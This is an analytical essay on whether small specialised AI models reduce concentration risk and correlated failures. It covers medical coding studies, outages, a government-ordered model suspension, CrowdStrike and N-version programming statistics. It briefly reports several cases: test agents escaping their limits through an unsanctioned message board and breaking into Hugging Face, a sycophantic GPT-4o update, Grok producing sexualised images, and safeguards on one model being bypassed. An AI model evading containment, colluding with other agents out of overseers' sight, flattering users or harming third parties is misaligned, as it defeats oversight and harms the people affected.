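# Small specialised AI models as a remedy for concentration and correlated failure

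## What the proposal is, and what "small" and "specialised" mean

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. A few large firms build the most capable ones, so a fault, attack or withdrawal at one firm can affect many customers at once. One proposed remedy is to replace these models, where a substitute is good enough, with many smaller models that each do a single job. Proponents hope the smaller models would fail separately, so that each failure would disrupt one clinic or bank rather than a whole sector.

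A hospital might pay for one chatbot service to turn written diagnoses into standard codes, sort letters from family doctors, and turn dictation into notes. Researchers have built separate models for each of these tasks.

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues, 2025) further trained eight downloadable language models on German medical catalogues to code diagnoses, and tested them on 2,024 tumour diagnoses from the University Medical Center Mainz. Before the extra training, the models gave the full correct code for 1.4% to 24% of the diagnoses, and afterwards for 41% to 58%. The trained models were still wrong about half the time, though some of the descriptions left out details needed to choose the code.

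In *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage*, Maarseveen, Glas and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers on referral letters to Dutch rheumatology clinics, one each for rheumatoid arthritis, osteoarthritis, fibromyalgia and the need for long-term care. Of the 5% of patients whom the rheumatoid arthritis classifier ranked highest, 45.9% turned out to have the disease, compared with 13.1% of those the clinics had actually seen first.

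The dictation case is the closest to a real replacement. *MDwAIstScheduler* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) describes a belt-worn device that drafts entries for a patient's record. An earlier prototype sent the doctor's speech to a speech recogniser and a language model in the cloud. The new version runs both on the device, and the doctor signs off each draft. Training the language model for the task raised the share of 98 test utterances it handled adequately from 48% to 98%.

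All three were tests and not yet part of daily care. But a hospital that used all three would no longer lose coding, sorting and dictation at the same time because of one outage elsewhere. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* lists avoiding cloud downtime among its reasons for running models inside the practice. The hospital would also have three systems to maintain, and two of them may be built on the same model family, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The belt-worn device runs a version of Qwen, as did some of the models in Mainz.

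### Where small models come from

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. At two bytes each, a common format, the 1.7 billion parameters of the language model on the doctor's belt take up about 3.4 gigabytes of memory, which a good phone can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and needs a server.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. It produces a base model, which people train further to make other models. Few users of AI do their own pretraining. One exception is NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, where Jiang and colleagues pretrained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens from patient records and 627 billion from the internet (*Generalist Foundation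 Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, 2025).

The usual route is to fine-tune somebody else's base model, which means continuing its training on examples of a particular task. For the Mainz model, Lenz and colleagues took 13,600 tumour descriptions from a public catalogue, put each into twelve phrasings of a request for its code, and attached the right code as the answer. This produced 163,200 question-and-answer pairs of this kind, out of 518,116 in total. The full set is tiny next to the text used in pretraining, and most of what the finished model can do with German sentences comes from the base model.

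Distillation is another way to obtain training examples. A teacher model, usually a large one, produces answers, and a student model trains on them. The student can therefore derive from two models, its base model and its teacher. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen base model on outputs from R1, DeepSeek's own far larger model.

Most of this activity depends on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Downloading also gives users some protection, because a developer can stop issuing new versions but cannot switch off a copy on a hospital's disk.

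### Defining "small" and "specialised"

The definition of "small" that best fits this debate comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia and elsewhere. They call a language model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough there to be practical for one user. They based the definition on a device because a parameter limit would soon be out of date. As of 2025, they were comfortable calling most models under 10 billion parameters small.

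*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026), from Lausanne University Hospital, uses a different limit. It includes models of up to 24 billion parameters because it defines "small" as able to run on the hospital's own server. Results for "small models" in different papers can therefore come from models of quite different sizes.

"Specialised" is harder to define. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, base their definition on the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. They call a system general if it offers many tasks and specialised if it offers a few well-specified services, however complicated its internal workings. They also consider counting a system's purposes, but find that the count depends on who describes it. If a language model translates messages on a social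 network, its purpose might be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token". They point out that a third definition, based on revenue, which they attribute to a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft, would make an investment firm's trading algorithm more general than a chatbot.

They concede that this definition is not fully rigorous. Taken literally, it would absurdly count a chatbot as specialised, because a chatbot has one text box and offers a single function, "continue this text". The definition works only if one counts the different jobs that people can get done through the box. Specialisation is then a property of the whole system as its users meet it, and fine-tuning alone does not guarantee it. A model fine-tuned to assign codes to tumours may still respond to a request for a poem, unless the software around it accepts only diagnoses. A giant general-purpose model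 can also be part of a specialised system, if users reach it only through a fixed form.

### Four properties that do not always go together

Advocates of small specialised models tend to picture models that are also built independently and run by their users. Being small, specialised, independently built and user-run are separate properties, and each offers a different kind of protection.

Smallness makes it affordable to have many models and to keep them on ordinary machines. Specialisation limits what anyone, including an attacker, can ask a model to do. A model is run by its user if the organisation that relies on it also controls the machine, so that no supplier's outage or policy change can stop it. The fourth feature, independence, is the only one that directly affects whether two models make the same mistakes. Two models are independently built to the extent that they share no base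 model, no teacher and little training data.

Some awkward cases show how far the properties come apart.

| Case | Small | Specialised | Independently built | Run by its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant recommender on a video site | No | Yes | Often | By the site, not by its viewers |
| Small general chatbot on a laptop | Yes | No | No, many people have the same download | Yes |
| Fine-tune rented from a large provider | Usually not | Yes | No | No |
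| Ten hospitals' fine-tunes of one small base model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very large open-weight model inside a hospital | No | No | No | Yes |

Specialisation alone does not reduce concentration. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters. Such a system is highly specialised, but its failures affect every viewer of the site that uses it.

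A small general chatbot has the opposite profile. In the Lausanne tests, Xu and colleagues gave six downloadable models, none fine-tuned by the hospital, a range of clinical tasks in French. Several were nearly perfect at finding a planted fact in a long letter. The best scored 0.33 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect, at spotting details that could identify a patient, such as names and telephone numbers. RoBERTa, an older type of model that researchers had fine-tuned for this task, scored 0.94. Evidence that specialised models do well is therefore not evidence that small ones do, or vice versa.

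Some systems that seem local depend on rented models. In *Factors and determinants of primary care to tertiary care referrals in Singapore*, researchers sorted referral notes into set categories with what they call an in-house model. However, it is based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, and runs on Amazon's servers, so for the purposes of concentration it is a general-purpose model. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a partly local system at a Taiwanese hospital. A speech recogniser that the hospital adapted itself transcribes a nurse's dictation, and then OpenAI's GPT-4o arranges the text into a note. If OpenAI's service stops, the system cannot produce finished notes, even if the recogniser still works.

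The case of ten fine-tunes matters most because it is easily mistaken for the proposal's success. Suppose ten hospitals each adapt Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model, to their own doctors' dictation. *Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (Koulouris and Maglogiannis, 2026) recommends this kind of procedure as a generic way to fit speech recognition to any field on modest offline hardware. It uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Each hospital ends up with a small, specialised model on its own machine. No single outage can take down all ten, but if Whisper mishears a certain accent or drug name and the local training does not correct it, all ten will mishear it too.

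*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the case in the table's last row, that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run an open-weight model of roughly a trillion parameters on a single machine inside its closed network since September 2026. The model is neither small nor specialised, yet the hospital no longer depends on an outside service to run it. An organisation worried only that a supplier might go down or withdraw a product therefore does not strictly need a small model, though a small one is cheaper.

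Independence also comes in degrees. Lang1 is about as home-grown as a hospital's language model gets, yet nearly nine-tenths of its pretraining text came from the internet, which other developers also draw on. The Dutch letter classifiers probably come closest to having all four properties, but the four classifiers were trained on the same pool of letters, so a quirk in how local doctors write could cause errors in several of them at once.

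### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case for the remedy needs six premises:

1. Dependence on a few models causes failures that strike many users simultaneously.
2. Small specialised models would fail independently of one another.
3. Each of them is less exposed to attack than a general-purpose model, or does less damage when it fails.
4. They are capable enough for the tasks in question.
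5. Their cost and upkeep are bearable.
6. Someone has reason to adopt them.

"Independently" is used here in its statistical sense, so learning that one model has failed on a case should tell you nothing about whether another has. The proposal's promised benefit to whole sectors depends on this premise. If the replacements tend to fail on the same cases, each hospital has taken on extra maintenance and the sector is about as likely as before to make the same mistake everywhere. The capability premise can be partly false without defeating the proposal, which asks for replacement only where possible. A hospital can use a small model to sort letters and keep a general one for open-ended questions.

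Few people defend all six premises together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue mainly on security grounds. They say that large models trained on mixed web data offer attackers more openings, and that a narrow component needs fewer privileges. They distinguish specialisation from decentralisation, since the members of a decentralised system may all be learning the same thing.

Belcak and colleagues argue for small models chiefly on grounds of cost. They hold that small models are good enough, and cheaper, for most requests from AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks). They treat greater diversity among developers as a welcome side effect. But their method for switching to small models is hard to reconcile with the premise that those models would fail independently. A firm records the requests its agent sends to a large model, groups them into tasks, and fine-tunes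 a small model for each, in some cases by training it to imitate the large model's answers. If a thousand firms trained small models to imitate the same large model, they would save money, but their models might well inherit the same errors.

India's finance ministry argues for small models on grounds of national independence. Its Economic Survey 2025-26 chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, warns that relying on foreign companies for AI would leave the country vulnerable to shifts in geopolitics, citing export controls on advanced chips. The ministry favours small models for particular applications, running on phones and personal computers, partly because India is short of the power, water and capital that large data centres need. It does not seek complete self-sufficiency, which it calls neither feasible nor efficient. It cites Belcak and colleagues in support of small models,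 so its national argument relies on their commercial one. Carruthers (2026), in *Smaller models are the future of AI sovereignty*, also rejects self-sufficiency as the goal and defines sovereignty as the ability to choose, govern, replace and if necessary abandon the AI systems on which institutions depend. That ability depends more on open weights and control of the machine than on model size.

Hospitals often have a more practical motive for using small models. Xu and colleagues used them because data-protection rules prevented patient records from being sent to outside services and their test server had only three graphics cards.

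## How reliance on a few models leads to simultaneous failure

The first premise is that dependence on a few models causes simultaneous failures. This could happen in four ways. A supplier can stop providing a model because of an outage, a price rise, a business decision or a government order. A fault can appear in one model that many organisations use. Models from different developers can make similar errors. And a failure in one system can spread to the next. A small model that runs on the user's own machine is a good defence against losing a supplier, but its value in the other three cases is much less certain.

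### How concentrated AI use is

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. Businesses buy mostly from three companies. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate is a year old, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

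The computing power that models run on is concentrated too. In *Britain must shape AI future*, a report on a speech by the UK's Technology Secretary, Kaye writes that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. A customer who switches from one model company to another may therefore still depend on the same data centres.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, had a section on market concentration and "single points of failure". It warned that if hospitals and banks relied on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. The 2026 edition has no such section, and its chapter on systemic risks covers only the labour market and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the omission does not mean they found that the risk had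 gone away.

### What makes a risk systemic

Economists developed the idea of systemic risk to describe banking crises. In the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, take over a much-cited definition from finance, which is the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts. From this and other definitions they draw four marks of a systemic risk:

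- It affects a large part of the system.
- The harm to the group can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals.
- The harm may be irreversible.
- The parts of the system interact, so the harm spreads in ways that nobody can fully predict.

A hospital that loses the model it uses to turn diagnoses into codes is worse off if every other hospital in the country loses its model in the same week. If only one hospital is affected, its staff can code by hand for a week, perhaps with help from an agency. If all of them are affected, the agencies run out of coders and the hospitals' bills go out late.

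Hacker and colleagues also describe four levels at which AI can create such a risk. One widely used model can fail. Several models can fail together, for example because their developers used similar data. A platform such as a social network can amplify a model's output. An institution such as a police force can build a model into its decisions and so entrench the model's biases. The single-model level includes both the loss of a supplier and a fault in a shared model. The two are worth separating because a hospital with its own copy of a model is safe from the supplier's outages but still has any fault the model had when it was downloaded.

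The European Union's AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues consider this a conceptual error, since less advanced models can also do widespread harm. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures. By the same reasoning, a small model that ten thousand clinics had downloaded could be a systemic risk.

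### Losing access to a model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most advanced model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

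Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, though customers using it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

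The customers who complained most loudly worked in computer security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the order ended companies' use of Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to ask the government to lift the ban. In Britain, the MP Alistair Carns said that hospitals had been piloting the withdrawn model (CXM, 2026).

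The damage seems to have been modest, mainly because Fable had been available for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models also kept working. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) noted that these included Claude Opus 4.8, so most customers could go back to a model they had been using the week before. The episode is good evidence that a government can switch off a model worldwide within hours, but weak evidence of how much damage this can do, because losing a model that had been part of daily work for two years would be much more disruptive.

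When the service came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Customers who rent a model have to accept such changes, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it.

Renting from two American companies would have given only partial protection. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. For twelve days from 26 June, only about twenty government-cleared partners could use it, according to Information Matters in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*. Nobody lost a model they already had, but one government restricted the newest models of two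 rival suppliers in the same month. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and noted in October that the government had still not published its framework.

#### Britain's review of its dependence

Britain asked for an exemption from the June order and, The Next Web reported, was refused. Saran (2026) reported in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that a House of Commons committee cited the episode in July as evidence of the country's dependence. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of the consequences of losing access to frontier models.

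Lumenova AI, a company that sells AI governance software, summarises the newspaper's report in *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). According to this summary, the review has two parts. The economic part examines what British firms lose if they go without a new model for even a few weeks while competitors abroad have it. The security part examines whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone repairs them.

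Small models do little about either worry, because both concern the gap between the newest models and everything else. A hospital's dictation model, for example, does not narrow that gap. Small models can serve the more modest aim of protecting services that already work.

Having data centres in the UK is not enough either. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* estimates that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only around 0.1%, because foreign companies own or control most of the rest.

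#### Ordinary outages

Most interruptions are shorter than the one in June and have more ordinary causes. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted many online services for much of the day, including the AI search engine Perplexity. The fault was unrelated to AI and occurred in the automated system that keeps track of the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia.

On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, left many people unable to reach ChatGPT, Claude or the social network X for about three hours. Although OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separate models, a customer who kept one as a fallback for the other could have lost both.

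According to Cloudflare, a database change doubled the size of a file that its software loads on machines across its network. The file, which supplies a specialised machine-learning model that estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a bot, exceeded a fixed limit and the software crashed. Because a large part of the internet depended on this bot detector, a fault in its supporting software made two of the world's leading general-purpose models unreachable.

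A small model on the user's own machine would have helped in all these cases, provided it could do the job. A doctor whose dictation software runs on a belt-worn device can keep dictating while Cloudflare is down or while the US government and Anthropic negotiate. The device can break, but all doctors' devices are unlikely to break at the same time. Owning a copy of the model also protects the user from price rises.

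This protection works only if every necessary step runs locally and the local model is good enough. The Taiwanese hospital does not meet the first condition, because its nursing notes pass through OpenAI. On the second, nobody has shown that a small model could replace Mythos in its most demanding security work. However, the withdrawn model, Fable, did have a substitute for one task. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that was not covered by the order and remained freely available, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found for the Amazon researchers.

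### A fault in one shared model

The best-known example of a shared fault comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the file that defines what its program looks for when detecting attacks on customers' computers. The program was set to read 21 pieces of information, but the computer supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing one crashed Windows.

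CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Recovery was slow because many of the machines could not start up properly to receive a correction, so technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand.

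All this happened on the customers' own computers, where the program ran without depending on a distant server. Local installation gave no protection because every machine accepted the same file within about the same hour. Some cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of the program to guard against this, but that setting did not apply to files of this kind.

A language model has failed in a similar way, though with milder effects. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began to reverse the update three days later.

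A crashed computer is easy to notice, but a faulty model can produce output that looks normal. A flattering chatbot still writes fluent answers, and a model that gives a tumour the wrong code still produces what looks like a valid one. Such faults could last longer than three days in a hospital where nobody checks the output against an independent source.

A local model can help when a fault comes with an update. Nobody outside the hospital can change a model it has downloaded, so a hospital that tests new versions before installing them can easily keep the old one. If the fault was in the model from the beginning, every hospital that downloaded it has the fault, and local control makes it harder to fix. OpenAI could reverse its mistake for all its users from one place. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each hospital then has to hear about it, install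 it and perhaps repeat its own fine-tuning.

### Similar errors in separate models

Models can fail together even when they share no supplier, file or machine. Hacker and colleagues give the example of financial institutions whose models were trained on similar data or have similar designs. In a crisis, these models may all recommend selling, which would make prices fall further.

Something close to this happened in August 2007. Some hedge funds used statistical models to decide which shares to buy and which to bet against, and each firm built and ran its own models. In the second week of August, many of these funds lost heavily within days of one another, while the stock market as a whole moved comparatively little. One Goldman Sachs fund lost around 30% of its value in a week and received $3 billion of new capital.

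The funds did not publish their models, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. It bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% between 7 and 9 August, and regained most of the loss on 10 August. Their explanation is that one or more large funds had to sell in a hurry, which moved prices against every other fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold too. Losses therefore also spread from fund to fund, but only because the models had chosen similar shares.

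This precedent raises doubts about small specialised models as a remedy. The funds' models were specialised and ran on computers that were modest by today's standards. Each firm owned the models it used and had built them in secret from its rivals. The models still behaved alike, probably because their builders had studied the same share-price history and much the same research.

The comparison has limits because traders affect one another through prices, and hospitals that code tumours do not. If twenty hospitals' models all misread the same rare diagnosis, one hospital's error does not make another's worse. The shared error can still do collective harm, because a national cancer registry that collects the codes would undercount the disease everywhere, and comparing hospitals would not reveal the mistake.

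Running small models locally does not in itself stop hospitals' models from failing at the same time. It helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and that has to be measured.

### Spread from one system to the next

In the CrowdStrike failure, each computer received the bad update file directly, not from another computer. In other cases, one system's output causes damage when it passes into a second system.

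Hacker and colleagues call the behaviour of Grok on X "a nearly perfect example". Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social network. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many users asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and it did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. Other image models could already make such pictures, but X gave people an easy way to request them and an audience that often included the victim.

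A small model on the victim's own computer would have made no difference, because the victims had not chosen to use Grok. X could not have prevented the harm just by using a smaller image model, since smaller models can make these pictures too. The harm depended on the model's connection to the social network. X could have refused such requests or stopped Grok from posting the results, whatever the size of the model.

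AI agents can also fail together because they can send messages to one another and run commands on other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, describes how several agents had escaped the limits of their test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. The committee's chair asked in the letter whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after the incident.

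In this case, agents passed messages to each other, and another organisation suffered the damage. Hugging Face could not have prevented this by using small models, since the attack came from OpenAI's models. Narrower permissions for the agents might have stopped it. A model that can only receive a referral letter and return one of four labels cannot post to a message board. Hospitals can impose that limit on a model of any size, but they would undo it by giving the model access to email, even if the model is small.

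## How much protection diversity gives: the arithmetic

Replacing one shared model with several different ones spreads failures out, so that fewer happen at the same time. It does not in itself reduce the total number of failures, which rises if the new models are less reliable than the old one. The size of the benefit depends on how often the models still fail together, and even a modest overlap can cancel it.

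### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals use the same model to turn diagnoses into codes, and the model fails in 1% of months (all figures in this example are invented). About once every eight years, the model fails and staff at all ten hospitals have to code by hand.

Now suppose that each hospital switches to its own specialised model, which fails in 3% of months, independently of the others. Every hospital loses its model three times as often as before, and in 26% of months at least one of the ten is coding by hand. But three or more hospitals lose their models in the same month only about once in thirty years. The chance that all ten fail in a given month is 0.03 to the tenth power, or about 6 in ten million billion. That number is too small to take literally, because something the calculation leaves out, such as a bad update to software that all ten use, would bring the models down together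 long before chance did.

The common-cause share is the fraction of a model's failures that strike all the models at once. If the share is a third, each hospital loses its model to a common cause in 1% of months and to a fault in that model alone in about 2%. Switching from the shared model has then made things worse, because all ten hospitals still lose their models together in 1% of months and each has three times as many failures as before.

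For a large enough group, the chance that all the models fail together is approximately *cp*, where *p* is how often each model fails and *c* is the common-cause share. Switching to specialised models therefore makes a total failure rarer only if *c* is smaller than the shared model's failure rate divided by that of the specialised models. Here that limit is 1% divided by 3%, or a third. If the specialised models failed in 5% of months, the limit would be a fifth. If they were as reliable as the shared model, switching would help whenever *c* was below 100%.

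Diversity makes total failures rarer but failures overall more common. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for hospitals to lose their models at the same time. Suppose an agency has enough coders to cover two hospitals at a time. The table shows the expected results over a century, where a "hospital-month" is one hospital without its model for one month.

| Over 100 years | One shared model | Ten independent models | Ten models, a third of failures common-cause |
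|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-months without a model | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| Months in which all ten fail | 12 | Practically none | 12 |
| Hospital-months the agency cannot cover | 96 | 3.5 | 97 |

If the agency could cover all ten hospitals at once, the shared model would be the best choice, because it fails least. Diversity is worth paying for when help is limited, though much of the benefit goes to hospitals other than the one paying for it.

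### Correlation and the effective number of models

Under the common-cause share, every failure affects either one hospital or all of them. In practice, four hospitals out of ten might fail together, so statisticians often use the correlation between two models' errors, written *r*. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together.

Suppose there are *N* models, the error of each has variance *s*² (a measure of how widely it swings), and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

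(1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *r* *s*²

The variance of the summed errors consists of *N* variances of *s*² each and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r* *s*² each. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error, *r* *s*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N*. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, which does not contain *N*.

A more intuitive way to put this is to ask how many fully independent models would give the same variance. This effective number of models is

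*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.3, ten models give as much protection as 2.7 independent ones. At 0.77 they are equivalent to only 1.3, so nine of the ten add little. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number of independent models can never exceed 1/*r*. Even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 3.3. Lowering the correlation among ten models from 0.3 to 0.1 helps more, raising their effective number to 5.3. The protection from diversity therefore depends heavily on how correlated real models are, and the next section covers the correlations that researchers have measured.

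When failures are rare, the correlation between the models' failures is close to the common-cause share. In the hospital example, a common-cause share of a third gives a correlation of about 0.33, which makes the ten models equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

The average correlation is not enough to work out how likely all ten hospitals are to fail together. Suppose they form five pairs, and each pair shares a model that has nothing in common with the other four. The average correlation between hospitals is then 0.11, and all ten fail together only if five independent models fail in the same month, which happens in about one month in 41 million. If the same average correlation came from a fault common to all ten, they would fail together in about 0.3% of months. Anyone assessing a sector therefore needs to know what each organisation shares and with which others.

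#### A simulated fleet of 256 agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents in finance. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the paper are their own. They simulated agents that handle customers' business and are occasionally attacked, and calculated how much money an operator would need to set aside per agent to cover its losses in 99% of cases.

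An operator with one agent would need $2,245 to cover losses in a bad month. With 256 independent agents, it would need $153 for each, much closer to the average loss of $59, because a bad month for one agent is usually an ordinary month for the rest. If all 256 agents ran on the same base model, it would need $782 for each, about five times as much.

Nagaraj and Lee say that a fleet on one base model earns no credit for diversification. In their own simulation, however, such a fleet still gains something, since $782 is about a third of what a lone agent needs. They also chose the degree of correlation and describe all their parameters as illustrative. The simulation therefore shows how expensive correlation would be at that level, but it is not evidence that agents on a shared base model are that correlated.

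Agents with different base models can still all move together if they rely more heavily on one another's judgement when under stress. This resembles August 2007, when hedge funds with separate models affected one another through prices.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when some of them proposed N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once, so a system of mediocre programs could be extremely reliable. Writing every program several times was expensive, so the method was used mainly in safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again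 because language models have made programs cheap to write.

#### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that would decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment.

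This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each of them on the same million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

But the programs did not fail independently. If they had, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two test cases, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

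The shared faults turned up at both universities, 3,000 miles apart, so contact between the students does not explain this. Some of the mistakes were natural. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two angles that would show this. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

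Having several versions still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of cases, while a group of three failed on 0.004%, a little over a twentieth as often. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on around 0.0001% of cases, less than a five-hundredth as often as a single program.

#### The dispute

The result angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that the problem was too small to allow much variety, and that the testing was inadequate. Avizienis argued that a more rigorous method would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

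Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A later UCLA study, which the critics cited as contrary evidence, counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make programs fail on the same case, so a count of identical faults does not show that programs fail independently. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

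A larger follow-up led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used twenty programs from four universities. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Knight and Leveson report that these programs did not fail independently either.

They had the stronger argument. Their critics may have been right that more careful development would remove some shared faults, but had no test showing that the remaining faults were independent. The wider question of how strongly faults correlate was still open in 2005, when Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk called it debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

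Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they tested, and said it might or might not hold for others. Their programs were also short, at no more than about a thousand lines. The experiment shows that separate development is not enough to make failures independent, but we cannot use it to estimate how correlated the failures of ten hospitals' coding models would be.

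#### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain that programs can fail together even when their programmers have had no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programmers who might have done the job, let θ(*x*) be the proportion whose programs would fail on input *x*. The average of θ(*x*) over all inputs is *p*, the failure rate of a typical program.

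On any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this, which equals

*p*² + the variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the chance that both fail would be *p*². Since the variance in difficulty across inputs cannot be negative, separately written programs fail together at least this often, and more often unless every input is equally hard. Making programs more reliable does not remove the problem, because a low failure rate can come from a few very hard inputs.

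Suppose that coding models get 3% of diagnoses wrong on average. Easy diagnoses make up 95% of the total, and each model gets 1% of them wrong. The other 5% are hard, perhaps because the tumour is rare or the doctor's wording is odd, and each model gets 41% of them wrong. Two models are then both wrong on 0.85% of diagnoses, over nine times the 0.09% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.26, so ten such models are worth about three independent ones, even if their developers worked separately and shared no data.

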